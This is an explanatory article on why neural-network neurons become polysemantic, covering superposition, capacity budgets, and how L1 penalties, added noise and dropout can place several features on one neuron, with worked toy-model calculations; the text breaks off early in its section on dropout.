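# How dropout and L1 penalties can give neurons mixed meanings when there are neurons to spare

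## Neurons, features and the explanation from too few neurons

Artificial neural networks consist of simple units called neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, after the linguists' word for a term with many meanings. Polysemantic neurons are a practical problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers examine the parts of a trained network to work out what it computes. If every neuron had one meaning, a researcher could label the neurons and read the computation off the labels, but with polysemantic neurons this often does not work.

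The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which each represent more than one property of the input, is that the network has more properties to track than it has neurons. Theory and small experiments support this well, but it doesn't explain why polysemantic neurons also appear in small networks that have neurons to spare. Two ordinary training techniques may be responsible in those networks: the L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of a network's activations or weights, and dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training. This section first covers the shortage explanation in some detail, because its mathematics determines where it stops applying.

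### The terms

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common function in this literature is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 has activation 5 on the inputs (3, 1) and activation 0 on the inputs (1, 3).

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French or a picture containing a dog's nose. Nobody has a fully satisfying definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and commits to none. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) settles on units of representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. Toy models avoid this difficulty because the experimenter builds the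 input from independent numbers, each of which is a feature by construction.

A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. It also shows a neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

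Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on what counts as "unrelated". Researchers usually find mixed neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and noticing that they fall into separate groups. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that the groups may share a word form. A neuron that is active for river banks and for savings banks may be responding to the word "bank". More seriously, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the top examples for randomly chosen directions form coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. A list of labels for a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is mixed, and even weaker evidence about why.

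Asking what one neuron means only makes sense if neurons are special. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a point in m-dimensional space, and each neuron is one axis of that space. The layer has a privileged basis when something about the network or its training treats those axes differently from all other directions. A ReLU does this because it acts on each neuron separately. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, are the standard example without a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and reversing this in the next layer's weights, gives a network that behaves identically. So there is no reason to expect the third number in the list, for example, to mean anything.

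An L1 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of either the activations or the weights. The activation patterns (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.42 respectively. The penalty therefore favours patterns that use few neurons, and it creates a privileged basis of its own.

Dropout sets each neuron to zero at random, with probability p, at every training step. In a layer of ten neurons with p = 0.2, it sets two to zero on average. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) describes the method as a way to stop the network from depending too heavily on particular neurons, and credits it to Srivastava and colleagues in 2014. After training, all the neurons stay on, with their weights scaled down to compensate. Dropout too singles out the axes, because it deletes individual neurons rather than diagonal directions.

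### Five features in two dimensions

Can a network really hold more features than it has neurons? Elhage and colleagues built about the smallest network that could settle the question. It is an autoencoder, which means that training rewards it for reproducing its own input after squeezing that input through a narrow middle layer. The input x is a list of n features. The network compresses it to m numbers and then tries to restore it:

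h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Column i, written W_i, is the encoding of feature i, and its entries are that feature's weights on the m hidden neurons. The transpose of W reconstructs the features from the hidden neurons, and b contains one adjustable constant (a bias) per feature.

The data are artificial. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I_i, which weights its errors in the loss:

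L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Multiplying out the two lines of the network gives the reconstruction of a single feature:

x'_i = ReLU( |W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

The term in x_i is the signal. The sum over j is interference from other features in the reading of feature i, and the dot product of two encodings determines how much one feature interferes with the other. Encodings at right angles have a dot product of zero, so they don't interfere. But m dimensions allow at most m directions that are all at right angles to each other. Once n exceeds m, the network must either leave out some features or represent them with interference.

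A network with two hidden dimensions, trained on five dense features of differing importance, gives the two most important features a direction each and ignores the other three. It represents all five when the features are sparse. If the five are equally important and each is active on 5 percent of inputs, their encodings point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

The dot products between encodings show why this works. Neighbours on the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, so encodings of length 1 have dot products of 0.31 and −0.81 respectively. When only feature 1 is active, at value 1, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, and a negative bias lets it remove the two outputs of 0.31 as well. The bias also lowers the output for feature 1, but the trained network compensates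 with slightly longer encodings. The scheme fails when features are active together. For example, when features 1 and 3 are both at value 1, the output for feature 1 drops from 1 to 0.19 even before the bias. But when each feature is active 5 percent of the time, about 77 percent of inputs contain no active feature, 20 percent contain exactly one, and only a little over 2 percent contain two or more.

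The trade-off is even clearer with two features in one dimension, a case that Shi and colleagues work through. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability 1 − S. A network that stores one feature and ignores the other has an expected squared error of 1 − S. A network that stores them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], and reads each back with a ReLU makes an error only when both are on and cancel each other, so its expected error is 2(1 − S)². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever each feature is on less than half the time. If each is on 5 percent of the time, the expected error is 0.05 when the network stores one feature and 0.005 when it stores both.

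This is called superposition. The network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Superposition depends on the nonlinearity, because without the final ReLU every leak counts as an error and the network never gains by representing more than m features. It also gets easier in bigger layers, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with m. This is a large part of why the idea is appealing as an explanation of language models, which plausibly deal with far more concepts than they have neurons in a layer.

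Strictly speaking, the pentagon model has no neurons that could be polysemantic, because its hidden layer h = Wx has no ReLU and therefore no privileged basis. For any rotation O, (OW)^T(OW) = W^T W, so rotating the hidden layer leaves the outputs unchanged and the pentagon can sit at any angle. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons, and its features did line up with the neurons. The neurons were monosemantic when the data were dense, and more of them became polysemantic as sparsity rose. At some settings, one network contained both kinds. These small networks were hard to train, so the published pictures show the best of 1,000 runs at each setting. They are evidence about the best solutions, and an ordinary run can reach a different one.

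### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this picture into bookkeeping. They assign each feature a capacity,

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The result lies between 0 and 1 and measures the fraction of a dimension that feature i has to itself. A feature with no encoding at all gets zero.

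If two features each have their own neuron, with W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1), then C_1 = 1/(1 + 0) = 1, and C_2 is the same. If they share the first neuron, with W_1 = W_2 = (1, 0), then each has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and the second neuron is unused. The split can also be uneven. If W_2 shrinks to (0.5, 0), then C_1 = 0.8 and C_2 = 0.2. For the pentagon, the denominator is 2.5, so each of the five features has two fifths of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues had already defined the "dimensionality" of a feature with a slightly different formula, and Shi and colleagues show algebraically that it is the same quantity.

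The capacities in a layer add up to at most m, and minimising the loss determines how this limited capacity is divided among the features.

A feature's marginal gain is the amount by which the loss falls when the feature gets a little more capacity. If features A and B each hold a fraction of a dimension and A has the larger marginal gain, moving a little capacity from B to A lowers the loss. At the optimum, then, all features with fractional shares must have equal marginal gains. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal gain is still above that common level once it has one, and gets no capacity if its marginal gain is below that level even at zero capacity.

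Sharing a dimension is worthwhile only if the gains are equal and returns diminish, so that each extra small fraction of a dimension adds less than the one before. If returns increase, moving a fraction from B to A makes the next transfer even more worthwhile. The transfers then continue until each feature has either a whole dimension or none, so superposition does not occur.

Which case holds depends on the data, and Scherlis and colleagues work it out exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The network has to reproduce Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i and the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The expected loss is

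(k − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

Here k is the average of x_i^4, known as the kurtosis. It equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when an input is mostly zero with occasional large values. The first sum measures how badly the network represents the features, and the second measures interference. A large k raises the loss from misrepresenting a feature relative to the loss from interference, which is how sparsity encourages sharing in this model.

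When k is 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. When k is above 3, features whose importance is above a cutoff get a full dimension, those below 2/(k − 1) times the cutoff get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. For example, an input that is zero eight times in nine and otherwise plus or minus 3 has k = 9, so features share when their importance is between a quarter of the cutoff and the cutoff. Sparser inputs widen that range. The exact boundaries are specific to this model and change with the activation function. But Scherlis and colleagues found the same three zones in networks with a range of activation functions, and the zones agree with the results of the earlier autoencoder experiments.

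### When there are neurons to spare

When m is at least n, there are enough dimensions for every feature, because no feature can use more than one. Giving one feature more capacity no longer means giving another less, so every feature that affects the loss at all should get C_i = 1.

The geometry agrees. Shi and colleagues give a floor for the total squared overlap among n encodings of length 1 when n exceeds m:

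Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

For five features in two dimensions, the lower bound is 7.5, and a regular pentagon achieves it. The bound falls to zero as the number of features, n, decreases to the number of dimensions, m.

When m is at least n, the task does not require neurons to mix features. In the toy autoencoder, feature i can have a weight of 1 on neuron i and zero on every other neuron, with all biases set to zero. The output is then ReLU(x), which equals x because the inputs are never negative. The loss is zero for any sparsity and importances, and every neuron in use is monosemantic. In the squared-activation model, orthogonal encodings with |W_i|² = v_i also make both sums zero.

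That claim is about the lowest point of the task loss, so polysemantic neurons could still arise. Training may not reach the lowest point. It may minimise more than the task loss, as it does with an L1 penalty or dropout. Several solutions may also share the lowest task loss.

Rotation is what makes it non-unique. Capacity depends only on dot products, and turning all the encodings together leaves every dot product as it was. Start from the tidy pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) and turn it by 45 degrees:

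W_1 = (0.71, 0.71)

W_2 = (−0.71, 0.71)

The encodings are still at right angles, so each feature still has capacity 1 and a linear readout recovers both perfectly. But each neuron now has a sizeable weight on both features, which makes it polysemantic even though there is no superposition.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, though the converse is false. Every feature that the network represents needs a weight on at least one neuron. If each of the m neurons responded to at most one feature, the network could therefore represent at most m features. A network in superposition represents more than m, so some neuron must respond to at least two.

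Scherlis and colleagues mention rotation as another cause of polysemanticity but don't pursue it, and Bereska and Gavves call it a trivial scenario. In a layer with a privileged basis, however, rotation can cause errors. If the two rotated neurons above have a ReLU and only feature 2 is on, at value 1, the first neuron receives −0.71, which the ReLU turns into zero. Reading the features back then gives 0.5 for each, when the correct values are 0 and 1. Errors of this kind push features towards the axes, but this pressure can disappear. When Elhage and colleagues gave their hidden layer a bias, training shifted all the neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU changes nothing, so the layer behaved like a linear one and rotation no longer caused errors.

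The arrangements so far compare as follows.

| Arrangement | n | m | Capacity of each feature | Total capacity in use | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | none |
| The same pair turned by 45 degrees | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | both |
| Both features on one neuron, the other idle | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | one |
| Opposite directions in one dimension | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | the only one |
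| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2 | both |

In the arrangement with an idle neuron, two features share one neuron while half the layer's capacity goes unused. No allocation that minimises the task loss alone has this form, so if it appears in a trained network, something other than a shortage of neurons caused it.

The word "superposition" can hide the difference because papers define it differently. Shi and colleagues define it as overlapping directions that a decoder can still read, and some pairs of features could meet that definition even in a layer with neurons to spare. They therefore need a separate measure, the number of readable features per dimension, to identify cases where features outnumber dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use the older sense, which requires features to outnumber dimensions and so distinguishes a shortage of neurons from other causes of mixed meanings.

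### Four proposed causes

The literature offers four explanations for why a neuron ends up polysemantic:

1. **Rotation.** The encodings are orthogonal but do not line up with the neurons. This needs no shortage, and it is easiest where nothing privileges the neuron axes.
2. **Shortage of neurons.** With n greater than m, the network represents the extra features by letting encodings overlap. This is superposition.
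3. **Chance at initialisation.** Random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and training keeps them there although other neurons are free. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* proposes this origin, known as incidental polysemanticity, and presents it as compatible with the shortage account.
4. **Redundancy under noise.** Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that noise such as dropout rewards a code that spreads each feature over several neurons, which discourages monosemantic ones.

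The 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves treats the redundancy that dropout induces as a separate hypothesis from rotation and superposition, but it omits chance at initialisation. Marshall and Kirchner agree with the shortage account that a network gains from superposition when it has more features to encode than neurons in a layer, and they add noise as a further pressure on the code. Redundancy, rotation, superposition and chance could easily all affect the same network. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

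## How an L1 penalty or noise places two features on one neuron by chance

Before training, a network's weights are random, so every neuron responds a little to every feature by chance. Training strengthens some of these accidental responses and removes the rest. If one neuron happens to start with the strongest response to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both, even if other neurons in the layer are unused.

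In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility in a toy network simple enough to analyse by hand. They posted it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, where readers' objections showed much of what the result depends on. A later version with two more authors, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, appeared at a workshop of the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference and adds a result about noise.

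### A network that sees one feature at a time

The network is close to the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. It has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least n, and the same weights compress the input and restore it:

x' = ReLU(W^T W x)

(The original post writes W for the transpose, so its formula is ReLU(WW^T x).) The model has no biases and no ReLU on the hidden layer. An L1 penalty of strength λ applies to the hidden activations. Each training input is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so it contains exactly one feature.

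These choices make the algebra very short. When feature i is on, the hidden activations are simply its encoding W_i, and output j is ReLU(W_i · W_j). A penalty on activations is therefore also a penalty on weights in this model. Writing W_ik for the weight of feature i on neuron k, the loss is

L = Σ_i [ (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik| ]

The first term is the error on the active feature, whose output should be 1. The second is the error on all the other features, whose outputs should be 0. Apart from the penalty, the loss is zero whenever every encoding has length 1 and no two encodings have a positive dot product. Negative dot products add nothing to the loss because the output ReLU turns them into zero.

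The weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, so the starting length of each encoding doesn't depend on the size of the layer. With 256 neurons, a typical starting weight is about 1/16, positive or negative. The penalty has to be weak compared with these weights, or it would push them all to zero at the start.

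### Three forces on an encoding

Gradient descent moves each encoding in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Differentiating the loss gives

dW_i/dt = (1 − |W_i|²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j) W_j − λ sign(W_i)

Here t is training time, roughly the number of steps, and sign(W_i) replaces each weight by +1, −1 or 0. (The first two terms really carry a factor of 4, which Lecomte and colleagues drop, since it amounts to a different λ and a different unit of time.)

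The first term, feature benefit, stretches the encoding W_i towards length 1 by multiplying every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change the weights' proportions. The second term, interference, pushes W_i away from any other encoding less than 90 degrees from it. The third term, regularisation, comes from the L1 penalty and pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed λ, regardless of its size.

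Leave interference aside for a moment. The size of a single weight then changes at the rate

d|W_ik|/dt = (1 − |W_i|²) |W_ik| − λ

The upward push is proportional to the weight and the downward push is constant. They balance at the threshold

θ = λ / (1 − |W_i|²)

Weights above θ grow and weights below it shrink. With λ = 0.01 and |W_i|² = 0.9, the threshold is θ = 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. A weight of 0.12 grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.002, and a weight of 0.08 shrinks at the same rate. An L2 penalty has no such threshold because it shrinks each weight in proportion to its size.

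### Why one weight survives

A fixed threshold would only remove the small weights and let all the larger ones grow. But this threshold rises during training.

The length of an encoding settles quickly to a value where feature benefit and regularisation nearly cancel, which happens when (1 − |W_i|²)|W_i|² is about λ Σ_k |W_ik|. Putting this into the formula for θ gives

θ ≈ |W_i|² / Σ_k |W_ik|

This threshold is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. If the encoding consists of 90 weights of about 0.1 each, then |W_i|² is 0.9, the sizes sum to 9 and the threshold is 0.1. Unless the surviving weights are all exactly equal in size, some are below the threshold. As these shrink to zero, the average rises, and weights that were above the threshold fall below it. Eventually one weight remains, with a size of about 1 − λ/2.

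If nothing else interferes, the largest of a feature's starting weights is the only one that remains at the end. The gap between any two nonzero weights grows in proportion to its size, at the rate 1 − |W_i|², so their order never changes. The starting weights therefore determine which neuron each feature will occupy, even though they are unrelated to what the features mean.

The process takes time of order 1/λ. Lecomte and colleagues show that the sum of the weights' absolute values barely changes until about t = 1/(λ√m), then falls roughly as 1/(λt) until it reaches 1. When m' weights remain, each is about 1/√m' in size and their sizes sum to about √m', so the number of nonzero weights falls as 1/(λt)². They also simulated a layer of 100,000 neurons with λ = 0.00001 and the interference turned off. For those values, the formula gives about 10,000 nonzero weights at t = 1,000, about 100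 at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000, so removing the last 100 or so takes most of the time.

### When two features pick the same neuron

Interference complicates this. At the start, encodings are random directions in a large space, so their dot products are small, around 1/√m. Half of them are positive and add to the loss. Training removes these positive overlaps exponentially fast by slightly changing many weights, and *Incidental polysemanticity* argues informally that feature benefit dominates at this stage whenever m is at least n. That claim is safe when m is many times n. When m equals n, the total interference on an encoding is about as strong as the feature benefit, so the weight that starts out largest may not stay largest. The post lists the probability that it stays largest as an open question.

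Once few weights are left, two encodings may share just one neuron. What happens next depends on the signs of their weights at that neuron.

If the two features have opposite signs on the neuron, their dot product is negative. The output ReLU clips it to zero, so neither feature exerts a force on the other. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision. Both features can stay on the neuron, one represented by positive activation and the other by negative.

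If the two weights on the shared neuron have the same sign, which is called a malign collision, the dot product is positive and both weights shrink. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the interference on the larger one is 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2 and on the smaller one 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. As it shrinks, its feature's encoding gets shorter, which lowers that encoding's threshold and lets its other weights grow, so the feature can move to a different neuron. A feature that has no other weights left by then can disappear from the network.

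### How many neurons end up mixed

With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. By symmetry, the largest weights of any two features are on the same neuron with probability 1/m. The signs are opposite half the time. Multiplying these gives the expected number of benign collisions:

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, which make 32,640 pairs, this works out as follows.

| Neurons (m) | Pairs with their largest weight on the same neuron | Pairs with opposite signs | Share of neurons that are polysemantic |
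|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 0.1% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained the network with n = 256 features and m between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons scaled as n²/m, and the factor of 1/4 was "fairly accurate". This is good evidence for the mechanism in this model, because the formula has no adjustable constants and the shortage explanation predicts no polysemantic neurons at any of these widths.

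It is a little surprising that the formula works so well when m = n. It counts pairs, and three features that start on one neuron make three pairs but only one mixed neuron. It also ignores the features that move elsewhere after a malign collision. A different count suggests why the errors cancel. Two features with the same sign can't both stay on a neuron, so each neuron offers two places, one positive and one negative. If the n features end up in n different places chosen at random from the 2m available, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is

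n(n − 1) / (2(2m − 1))

which is again close to n²/4m. For 256 features in 256 neurons it gives 63.9. This assumes that features which lose a collision land at random, which is an idealisation.

Widening the layer makes superposition unnecessary once m reaches n, but reducing the expected number of chance collisions, n²/4m, to one takes about n²/4 neurons. That is 16,384 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000 features.

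*Incidental polysemanticity* instead suggests changing the course of training by duplicating a neuron that represents two features, halving the outgoing weights so that later layers receive the same signal, and adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights. The hope is that after a few more training steps, each copy will take over one of the features. The post reports no test of this. In the toy model, the two copies would compete for each feature again, and each feature would settle on whichever copy the noise favoured. Both features would end up on the same copy about half the time, so separating most of the mixed neurons would take several rounds of duplication.

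### The penalty is indifferent to mixing

It would be easy to conclude that the L1 penalty favours polysemantic neurons. It doesn't. Let f_k be the encoding with a weight of 1 on neuron k and zero on every other neuron, and compare two arrangements of a pair of features:

| | Separate neurons | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | f_1 and f_2 | f_1 and −f_1 |
| Error on the feature that is on | 0 | 0 |
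| Dot product | 0 | −1 |
| Error on the feature that is off | 0 | 0, after the ReLU |
| L1 penalty for the pair | 2λ | 2λ |

The totals are identical. The same holds for a whole layer, so 256 features could occupy 256 neurons, 128 neurons in opposite-signed pairs, or any number in between at the same loss. The random initial weights determine which arrangement the network settles into, and the penalty then does not push it toward another.

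The tie is possible because the data are one-hot, which means no training input contains both features. In the earlier toy autoencoder, features sometimes occurred together, so putting two features on one neuron while another neuron went unused always raised the task loss. Here, each of the two features has a capacity of only 1/2 in the formula of Scherlis and colleagues, yet the network reconstructs every training input as well as it would with full capacity.

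Two features therefore end up on the same neuron by chance, not because the network stores them redundantly. By the end of training, each feature has only one weight, on one neuron, so removing a shared neuron destroys both of its features completely.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), an earlier study of a different toy model, found that an L1 penalty on activations can reduce mixing. A penalty that was too weak left more polysemantic solutions, and one that was too strong hurt performance on the task. A network with no penalty, whose biases started out negative on average, reached a lower loss than the best network trained with a penalty and was about as monosemantic. These experiments support part of Lecomte and colleagues' explanation, because they show that starting values can determine how mixed the neurons become. They also count against any general claim that L1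 penalties make neurons polysemantic.

### Inputs that contain two features

The first commenter on the forum post questioned its weakest assumption, that no input ever contains two features. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, probably to zero, if each feature were independently active with a reasonable probability and training lasted long enough.

With such inputs, the pair f_1 and −f_1 behaves like the two features in one dimension worked out earlier. They cancel when both are on, which adds an expected 0.005 to the loss per input if each is on 5 percent of the time. Sharing made room for a second feature in that example, but it has no benefit in a layer with free neurons.

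Lecomte agreed that the result is sensitive to this assumption, but he thought the assumption was fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features would very rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. The commenter found that plausible but wanted an experiment that varied how often features occur together, which the exchange doesn't include.

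A rough comparison of forces suggests that such an experiment might find that features mostly separate when q, the small probability that each feature is on, is much larger than λ, and that chance sharing mostly survives when q is much smaller. An input that contains feature 1 also contains feature 2 with probability q, so the force that separates features with opposite signs is about q times as strong as the force that separates those with the same sign, and it takes a time of order 1/q to act. The outcome depends on whether it acts before the L1 penalty finishes removing the spare weights, which takes a time of order 1/λ.

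Longer training may not help once the spare weights are gone. For a feature to move to an idle neuron, its weight b there has to grow from zero. A small b changes the feature's own output by only b² but adds λ|b| to the penalty. The added penalty is larger, so the weight goes back to zero. The commenter is probably right about features that often occur together, but two features that rarely do could share a neuron indefinitely, even though this makes the reconstruction slightly worse.

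This matters beyond the training loss because researchers often read features out of a layer with a linear map. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two sparse features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU leaves a fraction that vanishes as the features get sparser. A shared neuron of the kind described here is such a dimension, so the network's own readout recovers both features well, but a linear probe would recover at most half of each feature's variance.

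### Why the model needs a penalty at all

The same commenter asked why the L1 penalty was necessary. With one-hot data, a benign collision does not increase the loss with or without the penalty, so removing the penalty should make the layer even messier, with every neuron responding to many features.

Lecomte agreed that without the penalty every neuron would have a nonzero weight on each feature, but he didn't think this should count as polysemanticity. The hidden layer is linear, so without the penalty it has no privileged basis, and it is better to look at the angles between encodings than at individual neurons. The L1 penalty is meant to break this rotational symmetry. The commenter accepted this answer.

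With the L1 penalty, each neuron in this layer responds to far fewer features, which is odd given the claim that L1 penalties cause polysemantic neurons. When there are 256 features, each neuron responds at least slightly to all of them without the penalty, but to two at most with it.

Measuring the overlap between encodings gives a third answer, that the penalty hardly changes the total squared overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m. When m is much larger than n, training without a penalty would remove the positive dot products and leave the negative ones roughly unchanged. About n²/4 pairs would then have an average squared overlap of 1/m, for a total of n²/(4m). Training with the penalty gives the same total, because about n²/(4m) pairs overlap completely and the rest are at right angles. By this rough estimate, the penalty replaces many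 small accidental overlaps with a few complete ones, which is why it produces neurons that look clearly polysemantic.

### The missing ReLU in the hidden layer

Another commenter, Pavan Katta, read Elhage and colleagues as saying that a layer without a privileged basis has polysemantic neurons by default. He suspected that the new result might be a case of this, with encodings that hadn't fully aligned with the axes. He suggested that it would be convincing to find polysemantic neurons in a hidden layer with a nonlinearity and more neurons than features.

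The authors replied that alignment was complete. In the runs behind their graph of polysemantic neurons, every weight ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1. This rules out rotation as an explanation, but it doesn't answer the request for a hidden nonlinearity, which would make the model behave very differently.

Adding a ReLU to the hidden neurons changes the result for the pair f_1 and −f_1. When feature 1 is on, the neuron still has activation 1. When feature 2 is on, the neuron receives −1 and the ReLU outputs 0, so the hidden layer carries no information about feature 2. A feature on a single neuron now needs a positive weight there. Two features that share a neuron must therefore have the same sign, and the output can't distinguish them. Every collision becomes malign, and the count of n²/4m no longer applies.

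This is a serious gap, because the neurons that made polysemanticity well known activate positively for more than one feature. The InceptionV1 neuron described earlier, for example, is active for both dog noses and metal poles. The toy neuron has positive activation for one of its features and negative activation for the other. Chance might still place two features on a ReLU neuron with the same sign, but the network would need some other way to tell them apart.

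*Incidental polysemanticity* mentions the possibility that two features sharing a neuron never occur in the same context, and that the rest of the layer shows which context applies. The neuron could then represent one thing in computer code and another in poetry, and later layers could use other neurons to decide between them. The post gives a possible toy model of this case in separate working notes. It also acknowledges that L1 penalties are not very common in practice and that modern networks get their privileged bases mainly from other sources. Nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, might produce a similar winner-take-all dynamic, but the post leaves both for future work.

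### Noise in place of a penalty

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* extends the account to random noise added to the hidden activations during training. This noise can also concentrate each feature's encoding on a single neuron, provided it has negative excess kurtosis. Two features can then land on the same neuron by chance, as with an L1 penalty.

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and negative for noise whose values are rarely much larger than their typical size. Its lowest possible value is −2, which occurs when the noise is always either +σ or −σ with equal probability.

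A short calculation shows how the shape of the noise could matter. Add independent noise ξ_k with variance σ² to each hidden neuron. The readout of feature j then picks up the noise

Σ_k W_jk ξ_k

Its variance is σ²|W_j|², which depends on the length of the encoding and not on how many neurons share it. So if the output layer were linear, a squared-error loss would give no reason to concentrate the weights. The excess kurtosis does depend on the arrangement. It equals the excess kurtosis of the noise on one neuron multiplied by

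Σ_k W_jk⁴ / |W_j|⁴

This factor is 1 when the encoding uses one neuron and 1/m when it spreads evenly over all m neurons. Spreading the encoding combines noise from many independent sources, so the total is closer to a bell curve, whatever the shape of the noise on each neuron. With only one neuron, the noise keeps its original shape.

If each neuron's noise is independently +σ or −σ with equal probability, a readout with a weight of 1 on one neuron is always off by exactly σ. With a weight of 1/2 on each of four neurons, the error has the same variance, but its size is 2σ an eighth of the time, σ half the time, and zero three eighths of the time.

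This difference affects the loss because of the output ReLU. Suppose feature j is off and its encoding has a slightly negative dot product with the feature that is on, which leaves a margin of σ/2 below zero. Only noise larger than the margin passes through the ReLU. The expected squared error is then 0.125σ² for the encoding on one neuron and 0.203σ² for the encoding on four, so the loss favours the concentrated one. Without a margin, both errors would be 0.5σ². Pushing a dot product below zero always reduces the noise that passes through, so the loss also favours margins. This calculation shows that the loss favours concentration, but not that training will concentrate every encoding fully.

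In this network, moderate noise makes the loss slightly lower when two features share a neuron, which the L1 penalty didn't do, but chance still decides which features share. Two features on separate neurons have a dot product of 0, so each has an expected squared error of σ²/2 while the other is on. The pair f_1 and −f_1 has a dot product of −1, which leaves a margin too wide for moderate noise to cross. This advantage depends on the network having no biases, since a small negative bias on each output could provide a margin without any sharing.

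There is separate evidence that noise can make a network's activity sparser. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training with random noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, which lead neurons to fire rarely and specialise in the high-variance features of the data. Schaeffer also co-wrote both versions of the incidental account. The finding makes it somewhat more plausible that noise can start a winner-take-all process. But a neuron that fires rarely may still be monosemantic, so the finding doesn't show that noise produces mixed neurons.

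### Why dropout is a different case

Dropout is the most familiar way of adding randomness to a hidden layer, so it is tempting to apply the kurtosis result to it directly. A dropout mask multiplies each neuron's activation by 0 with probability p and otherwise by a constant. Its excess kurtosis is

(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

At p = 0.5 this is −2, the lowest possible value. It is 0.25 at p = 0.2 and about 5.1 at p = 0.1, and it changes sign near p = 0.21. If only the mask's shape mattered, encodings would become concentrated when half the neurons were dropped but not when a tenth were.

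But the theorem concerns noise added to the activations, whereas dropout multiplies them. Added noise reaches every neuron, including the silent ones, and so disturbs the readouts of features that are off. In the calculation above, this is the only reason to concentrate an encoding. Dropout leaves silent neurons at zero, so a feature that is off and has a neuron to itself picks up no noise. Dropout instead affects features that are on, and a feature encoded by a single neuron vanishes completely whenever dropout removes that neuron.

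## Why dropout favours codes that spread each feature over several neurons

If a single neuron carries a feature, dropout erases the feature with probability p. If the network spreads the feature over k neurons, at least one of them survives with probability 1 − p^k, and all of them survive with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5, going from one neuron to three raises the probability that at least one survives from 0.5 to 0.875, but lowers the probability that all survive from 0.5 to 0.125.

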